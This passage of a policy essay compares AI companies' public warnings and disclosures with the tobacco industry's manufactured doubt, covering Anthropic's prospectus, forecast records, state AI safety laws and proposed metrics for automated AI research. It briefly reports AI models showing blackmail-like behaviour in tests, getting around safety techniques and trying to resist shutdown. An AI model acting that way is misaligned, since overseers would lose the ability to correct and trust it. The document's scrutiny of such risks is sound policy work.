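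Some other warnings describe faults that no customer would want. Anthropic disclosed that its models had shown "behavior resembling blackmail" in tests and had become better at getting around some safety techniques. It said that its ability to measure how well the models follow its intentions "may decline as a result". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

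In its prospectus, Anthropic described the acceleration of its research as both a risk and an asset. In the risk section, it warned that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so a misbehaving model could corrupt that work. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", and says the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without it. The safety campaigner Max Tegmark accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting about it to investors. But the prospectus is public, and investors could read about both the advantage and the danger in it.

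Another contrast, between Anthropic's filing and a public promise by Amodei, looks worse for the company. Mowshowitz thought the filing understated how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, and noted that it would mostly slow down only if its competitors did too. When Amodei rang the opening bell on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but a shareholder who read the filing and a worried member of the public who heard the promise could expect different things.

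Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day. Investors were not frightened off, but we can't tell from this whether the warnings attracted them, since they could also see that revenue had multiplied.

Anthropic's opponents were able to use the warnings against it. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". David Sacks, an investor close to President Trump who has long accused Anthropic of exploiting safety fears, said Anthropic's share sale "must be paused" while somebody investigated Coxon's claims. Senator Elizabeth Warren also cited the risks when she demanded more scrutiny of the sale. A delay could have been very expensive for the company.

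Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which also develops AI, went public in June and that OpenAI should follow in 2027. If OpenAI's filing includes much the same warnings as Anthropic's, Anthropic's will look more like routine legal caution than a distinctive way of attracting buyers.

### What securities law punishes

Under American law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement made a false claim or left out something a reasonable investor would have considered important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Congress protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits if the company adds suitable cautions, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. Suing over an essay or interview is generally harder, because investors must show that the speaker lied or was reckless.

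Regulators can also act against "AI washing", which means claiming to use AI when you don't, or exaggerating what your AI does. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* says AI washing is widespread but that there are also genuine breakthroughs.

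An investigator can check whether a firm uses the software it advertises. It is much harder to prove that an AI developer overstated how much its models speed up research, because that speedup can be defined in several ways and the company may have believed its own estimate. The AI-washing cases therefore probably deter firms with no real AI more than they restrain the leading developers.

The law also punishes exaggerated progress more than exaggerated danger. A company may be sued for leaving out a serious risk but seldom for listing an unlikely one. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have wanted to mention extinction even if nobody at the company thought it likely, so the warning is poor evidence of either sincerity or marketing. The revenue figures are more credible because overstating them would have exposed Anthropic to serious penalties.

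### Present harms and convenient rules

Kayser-Bril argues that fear of the future also helped companies in politics. Before 2023, official papers on AI risk dealt with proven problems such as discrimination. In March of that year, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in developing more powerful AI, and in May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement about extinction. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the statement's words and praising voluntary rules written by American companies. A few months later, she pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

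The sequence is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril offers no evidence that one step caused the next. Politicians who wanted weaker rules could give other reasons, and opponents of regulation usually talk about innovation and red tape. The EU also later adopted most of the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend. Kayser-Bril finds it telling that none of the executives who called for a pause kept to it. That is a fair criticism of Musk, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a different statement, which contained no call for a pause.

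Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned the strategy together and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked. No document shows that they did either. The case against the tobacco companies would be far weaker if it depended only on who benefited.

Investors who oppose regulation make a similar accusation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz compared AI's critics on its website to the "Baptists" and "Bootleggers" of Prohibition. Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, while bootleggers wanted a ban because they could profit from selling it illegally. The comparison implies that some people who warn about AI want rules that will enrich them. The firm profits from weak regulation, so its motives deserve the same suspicion.

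These accusations are hard to combine, because Kayser-Bril thinks talk of extinction leads to weak, voluntary rules, while Andreessen Horowitz thinks it leads to strict rules that favour insiders. Either could be right about a particular law. But if weak and strict rules both count as proof that the warnings were self-serving, no outcome could refute that claim, which was also the problem with the tobacco industry's demand for proof.

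### How the forecasts turned out

If AI companies habitually exaggerate progress, their forecasts should have failed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated it most.

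| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
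| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts of the two test scores were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the mathematical breakthroughs in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

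Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months. A one-year delay is short, but it triples the predicted time. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, something promised in five years could take 15. Leaders have an advantage over outsiders in forecasting, because they know what their companies are building and can direct money towards the results they have predicted.

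Todd has a stake in the verdict because he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030, and readers accused him of falling for company hype. But he reports his own mistakes, including giving the mathematical breakthrough a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and most of the results are easy to check.

An earlier scoring, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, found outside forecasters more accurate than Todd did. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for several other tests were also close, though the one for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. The difference from Todd's findings may be partly due to timing, since many of the forecasts he examined were for the end of 2026, by which time AI had progressed much further.

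So the record of these 18 months does not support the charge that companies greatly exaggerated technical progress. It is weaker evidence about the economy, because Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or national income by now, and there has been none. It is no evidence about catastrophe, because a chief executive who is right about test scores can still be wrong about the chance of extinction, and nobody can check that estimate against results.

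### What researchers said anonymously

Researchers who speak anonymously have less reason than executives to advertise their companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked at leading AI companies or had recently left them, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

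Even if all 11 current and former company researchers were among those 20, the other nine came from the remaining 14 people. The concern was therefore not limited to people whose employers might profit from it.

The sample was probably more worried than the field as a whole. Of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, only about one in seven accepted. The team looked for people who had written papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", recruited others from related workshops, and found ten through professional contacts and recommendations. It also used Claude, an Anthropic model, to sort some of the answers into categories.

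The researchers disagreed about what would happen. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 16 of those interviewed doubted at some point that improvements would be self-reinforcing. So at least 11 people both ranked the risk among the most serious and doubted a central part of the theory. Someone repeating a marketing message would be unlikely to add that doubt.

Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were. The interviewees suggested three reasons: people who expect such growth are more likely to join AI companies, employees have repeatedly seen their models beat expectations, and companies exaggerate because they answer to investors. One start-up founder said a leading company might need to raise another $20 billion every year, which depended on "managing investor expectations".

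If company researchers have seen more evidence, outsiders should move towards their view, but if the companies attract believers or reward exaggeration, outsiders should discount it. The interviews cannot distinguish between these three explanations. In the year since, however, events have been closer to what the insiders expected, and Field now thinks it unsafe to dismiss self-improving AI as promotional hype.

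Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use, mainly to protect their lead. Only four expected a public release. A company that kept its best model internal would have less to gain from advertising it and could understate its progress, the opposite of what critics of hype predict.

### Telling a warning from a sales pitch

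Ball's claim about where the story came from is wrong. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion dates from the 1960s, and the theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom developed it years before companies sold chatbot subscriptions. Anthropic's early warnings are weaker evidence of sincerity. The company had little revenue when Amodei signed the 2023 statement, but a start-up with little revenue depends on investors and has good reason to impress them.

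Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They respond to the charge that AI leaders spread fear as marketing in "Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders?", a page on the book's companion site. They argue that executives' motives have no bearing on how very intelligent machines would behave, and that even a chief executive who exploits fear to sell a product might be building something dangerous.

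That is a good reply when anyone can examine the argument for danger. It is less useful for claims about research acceleration, because outsiders have to rely on the company's own surveys and internal records. The company's motives are a legitimate reason to ask for better evidence for these claims, but not to assume that they are false.

A warning deserves more credit when it identifies a fault in the company's own product. "Our models have tried to resist being shut down" is an awkward thing to tell a customer, while "AI will be the most powerful technology in history" could be used in an advertisement. A precise warning also deserves more credit. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Amodei said in September that AI could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. If this hasn't happened by next September, he can still say that it could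 have. It would be easier to hold him to a stated probability with a list of the evidence that would change it.

A company's actions are more persuasive evidence of its beliefs when they cost it money. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up business on principle, but only indirect evidence that its leaders believe their warnings about extinction, because the dispute was about something else.

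Field suggests that a US government centre regularly hold anonymous interviews with researchers at the leading companies about what they are seeing and what they expect. If the researchers privately expected much slower progress than their employers announced, hype would be the most likely explanation. If they expected faster progress, the companies would look more like Exxon.

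## How company evidence was brought into the open, and the rules for AI

Anonymous interviews would show what AI researchers believe, but a company's own files are better evidence of what it knew and when. Outsiders needed about 40 years to get such files from the tobacco industry.

### How the tobacco files came out

The first lawsuit against the tobacco industry dates from 1954. *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) reports that the companies handed over almost no internal documents during the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, and about 1.7 million pages during the 1980s. Walburn, who represented Minnesota against the industry, believed that hiding documents was one of the main reasons it kept winning.

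Whistleblowers made the first big disclosures. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, copied thousands of pages of the company's confidential papers. In 1994 an anonymous source sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who gave it to the university's library. Glantz (2025), in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*, puts the original collection at 1,381 documents, or about 9,000 pages. Brown & Williamson sued to have the papers removed and lost, according to the UCSF Library. CBS's *60 Minutes* also ran stories on Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former chief scientist.

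Minnesota sued tobacco companies in 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The Third Bit's *Taming Tobacco* explains that this kind of claim was harder to defeat than a smoker's own lawsuit because the companies could tell a jury that a smoker had accepted the risk, but they could not use that defense against a state.

Walburn's team asked for the rest of the companies' papers, though many lawyers thought the leaked ones were all they needed. The companies' lawyers replied that they did not understand phrases such as "smoking and health", and sent thousands of pages about tobacco beetles. The team spent 16 months fighting for the indexes that the companies' lawyers had made of their own files, and got them only after eight orders from the trial court and the companies' failed appeal to the US Supreme Court. In four years the companies produced about 35 million pages, nearly 4,000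 times as many as in the leaked collection. The team read them page by page and copied 1 or 2 percent.

The companies had claimed legal privilege over about 40,000 of the documents. Courts ordered their release, in some cases because they contained science rather than legal advice, and in others because privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud. One was R.J. Reynolds chemist Alan Rodgman's 1955 survey of cancer studies, which had been in a lawyer's files for 40 years. In 1978, an official at the industry's research body joked that it should be renamed the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research".

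Another document described a 1958 visit by three British scientists to almost every American tobacco company. The scientists wrote that, with one exception, the people they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. Walburn thinks such papers would have changed the history of tobacco litigation if the companies had produced them in the 1950s. She is an interested party, but it is hard to see how the companies could then have kept telling juries that the link was unproven.

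The record is still incomplete. Thomas Osdene, a senior research official at Philip Morris, wrote a note about shipping documents to a laboratory in Cologne, Germany. He also asked colleagues to send important letters to his home, where he would "act on them and destroy" them. Companies continued to withhold some papers as privileged or as trade secrets, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*.

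The tobacco companies settled with Minnesota in May 1998 and had to open two document stores to the public for ten years, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England. Later that year, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, under which the main American companies agreed to make yearly payments, restrict their advertising and put their documents online. UCSF opened a permanent archive in 2002. It held 92.6 million pages by September 2021, when the last court-ordered disclosure ended, as Glantz (2021) reports in *Tobacco documents*.

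| Year | Event | Years after the Plaza Hotel meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Leak of the Brown & Williamson papers | 41 |
| 1998 | Settlements open the companies' files | 45 |
| 2002 | UCSF opens its archive | 49 |
| 2006 | Judgment in the federal racketeering case | 53 |
| 2017 | Companies first run court-ordered corrections | 64 |

### The racketeering judgment

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law best known for its use against organised crime. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had deceived the public for about 50 years. In a passage quoted in Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009), she wrote that they had "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research", destroyed documents, and wrongly claimed legal privilege over many thousands of others. But the Los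 Angeles Times reported that she found no proof of the government's claim that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

Kessler ordered the companies to stop making false statements, drop terms such as "light" and "low tar", and publish corrections about the dangers of smoking. The companies also had to keep publishing documents from smoking lawsuits for 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports that, after lengthy appeals, the corrections first ran on prime-time television and in major newspapers in November 2017, 11 years after the order.

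In *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the manufacturers' liability. It agreed with Kessler that the companies did not have to give up their past profits from the deception or pay for programmes to help smokers quit, because RICO orders can only prevent future violations.

The appeal also produced a principle that could apply to selective sharing. A half-truth counts as fraud if a company intends it to create a false belief that benefits the company. Judges can infer that intent from circumstantial evidence, including a pattern of company research that points to a particular conclusion, though the research can serve as evidence only once someone outside the company has seen it.

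Evidence of acceleration would be useless if it took 41 years to come out, since OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lawsuits can be faster, like the ones that exposed Meta's internal emails, but the climate cases have been almost as slow.

### What the state laws require

Three American states now require AI developers to disclose some safety information without a lawsuit. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the third when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

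| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Public documents | Safety framework; report with each new model | Safety framework; report with each new model | Safety framework; report with each new model |
| Deadline for telling the state about a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

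Neither California nor Illinois requires companies to disclose how much AI is speeding up their research, and New York's law follows the same template. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the Californian law, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's control. A company whose research had doubled in speed would not have to report it unless the company decided that the speedup made such an incident more likely.

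If it did decide that, the evidence would probably reach the state in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public cannot request these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Large developers in Illinois must also send summaries to the state's emergency agency, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

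This confidential channel matters because a Californian developer must publish a report on a model only when it lets outsiders use it. Anthropic would not have to publish one for its unreleased Model 2. The three laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the definition of the models covered.

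The rule most relevant to manufactured doubt is a ban on false statements. In California, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not make one about how it is following its own safety framework. This could cover claims about acceleration, since Anthropic's repeated finding that it has not crossed its threshold for faster research is a statement about its framework. A company with no such threshold would not have made that statement, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to leave the threshold out.

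The ban does not apply to a company's good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. This rightly protects honest mistakes, but it means an investigator would need internal documents to prove a violation.

Illinois's auditors may be able to see those documents. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, an auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its duties, including the ban on misleading statements. The auditor may read the unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. If Anthropic removed internal measures of research speed from a risk report published under this law, an auditor could read them. After the audit, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of it. The audits begin in January 2028, two months before OpenAI's target date for an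 automated researcher.

The fines are small. Late changes to California's bill cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly analysis. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). At its revenue rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 16 minutes, so a fine would hurt mostly through bad publicity.

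California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, but their protections don't cover everyone who might have evidence. California removed contractors from its protections, so Williams, who worked for an outside law firm and not for Brown & Williamson, might not have qualified. The Illinois Senate's version covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without that responsibility who noticed that research had sped up might not qualify either.

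### Federal demands and promised auditors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand evidence from companies without waiting for a leak. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC has demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

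The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so its staff can compare what a company told customers with what it wrote internally. Nobody could apply this private-knowledge test to the cigarette companies until their files became public. But the reported demands include nothing about the speed of research, and an investigation does not necessarily make documents public.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know the standards. The auditors could still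 start about a year earlier than those in Illinois.

### What governments could ask for

Casper and colleagues drew up their 15 goals as a way to produce evidence, and most of them concern documents. Governments would set up an AI institute and make developers register their advanced models. Developers would also have to document:

- each model's intended uses and basic facts such as its size
- their own risk assessments and those of outsiders
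- their plans for reducing risks
- what they learn by monitoring models after release
- their security measures and shutdown procedures
- the computing power they use

Regulators would see all of this in full, and the public would see a redacted version. Courts could compare one developer's documents with its competitors', a power that none of the seven jurisdictions Casper and colleagues examined had adopted by February 2025. The remaining goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and have incidents reported promptly.

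Lawsuits would put pressure on careless companies, because a lawyer could show a jury that a competitor had tested for a danger the defendant ignored. But none of the 15 goals requires a company to measure whether AI is accelerating its research. The rule on computing power comes closest, because it would cover what the power is used for.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that would fill this gap. They warn that companies might understate automation for fear that governments will intervene, but they also expect companies to publish strong test results for marketing and leave out weak ones. Companies could bend most of the metrics in either direction, as these five show:

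| Metric | What it records | How a company could exaggerate automation | How a company could understate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Hours spent doing research directly and hours spent directing or checking AI | Count any task done with an AI tool open as AI work | Count checking AI's code as ordinary debugging |
| Use of computing power | Shares going to training, experiments, customers and the company's own AI agents | Count routine testing as work by agents | Count agents' work as experiments |
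| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research spending | Include computing that serves customers | Charge research computing to a product budget |
| High-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped choices such as which model to train | Count a decision if AI drafted the memo | Leave AI's early suggestions out of the survey |
| Computing efficiency | How much less computing a model needs to reach a fixed test score | Report the test that improved most | Report the test that improved least |

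Some of these metrics can also mislead even when a company reports them honestly. Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else. Its capital share is 6/8, or 75%. If AI automates enough work to halve the $2 billion, the share rises to 6/7, or 86%. The share also rises to 86% (12/14) if the company automates nothing, keeps all its staff and doubles its computing budget to train larger models.

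Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If the company's own agents were using much more of its computing power and its researchers were writing less code themselves, automation would be a better explanation than larger training runs. A company that wanted to deceive a regulator would have to falsify several records consistently, including some that it also keeps for accounting or tax purposes.

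Even when companies report them honestly, the metrics have two weaknesses. Most record automation only after it has happened. They could also miss the most important change. AI might do nearly all the research while people still choose its direction, which would limit the overall pace. If AI then took over that choice too, research could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely moved.

### Objections to disclosure

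Companies have a good reason to keep some of this information secret. Competitors can learn what a company is working on from how it divides its computing power, and Chan and colleagues rate that metric as highly sensitive. They suggest that governments collect it in confidence and perhaps publish only totals for the industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a company that is speeding up much more than the others. If research were going 1.2 times as fast at four companies and three times as fast at a fifth, the average would be 1.56, and the public would not learn that one company had tripled its pace.

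California and Illinois let developers redact trade secrets from published documents, but require them to describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the originals for five years. Tobacco companies abused a similar exemption, legal privilege, and judges in Minnesota exposed this only because the state's lawyers challenged the privilege claims one after another. Redactions that nobody is entitled to challenge would be much easier to abuse.

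Fear of helping competitors is a weaker reason to publish nothing. OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026 and Anthropic published its own in December, even though the curves help competitors see where each company stands. A rule covering every large developer would also be fairer than voluntary disclosure, because each company would get its competitors' information in return for its own.

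The cost depends on the metric. Most companies could calculate their capital share from existing accounts and survey their staff cheaply. A randomised trial comparing researchers working with and without AI is expensive because it takes up the time of highly paid people. Casper and colleagues point out that leading developers have already promised some of the most burdensome items on the paper's list, such as risk assessments. Even a randomised trial would be a small cost for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but it might not be for a start-up, which is a good reason to exempt small companies.

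The objection that disclosure rules will teach companies to write less down is harder to answer. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 case about a dangerous car, as one the company lost partly because its employees had discussed the risk in writing. Tobacco lawyers drew a similar lesson and took control of the research. A company with a legal duty to assess risks cannot stay completely silent, but it can still fulfil that duty with a bland document and discuss the risks frankly by phone.

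AI companies may find it harder to avoid leaving a record, because AI agents keep detailed logs. Chan and colleagues note that these logs can make an agent's work easier to audit than a person's. A manager can tell engineers not to put their worries in an email, but the company needs the agents' logs to find out why an experiment failed. As agents take over more of the research, their logs will capture more of the evidence of acceleration, whether or not anyone wants a record of it. A rule against deleting the logs might therefore be more useful than requiring another report.

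Someone independent still has to read the companies' documents. METR agreed to let Anthropic veto its review of the company's risk report, and a commercial auditor would have a stronger reason to please its client. The Illinois Senate's version of the bill bans auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other and bars developers from making the fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it the next year. So few companies build the most advanced models that losing one as a client could cost a specialist auditor much of its income. A state agency could remove most of that pressure by assigning the auditors and charging developers for the work.
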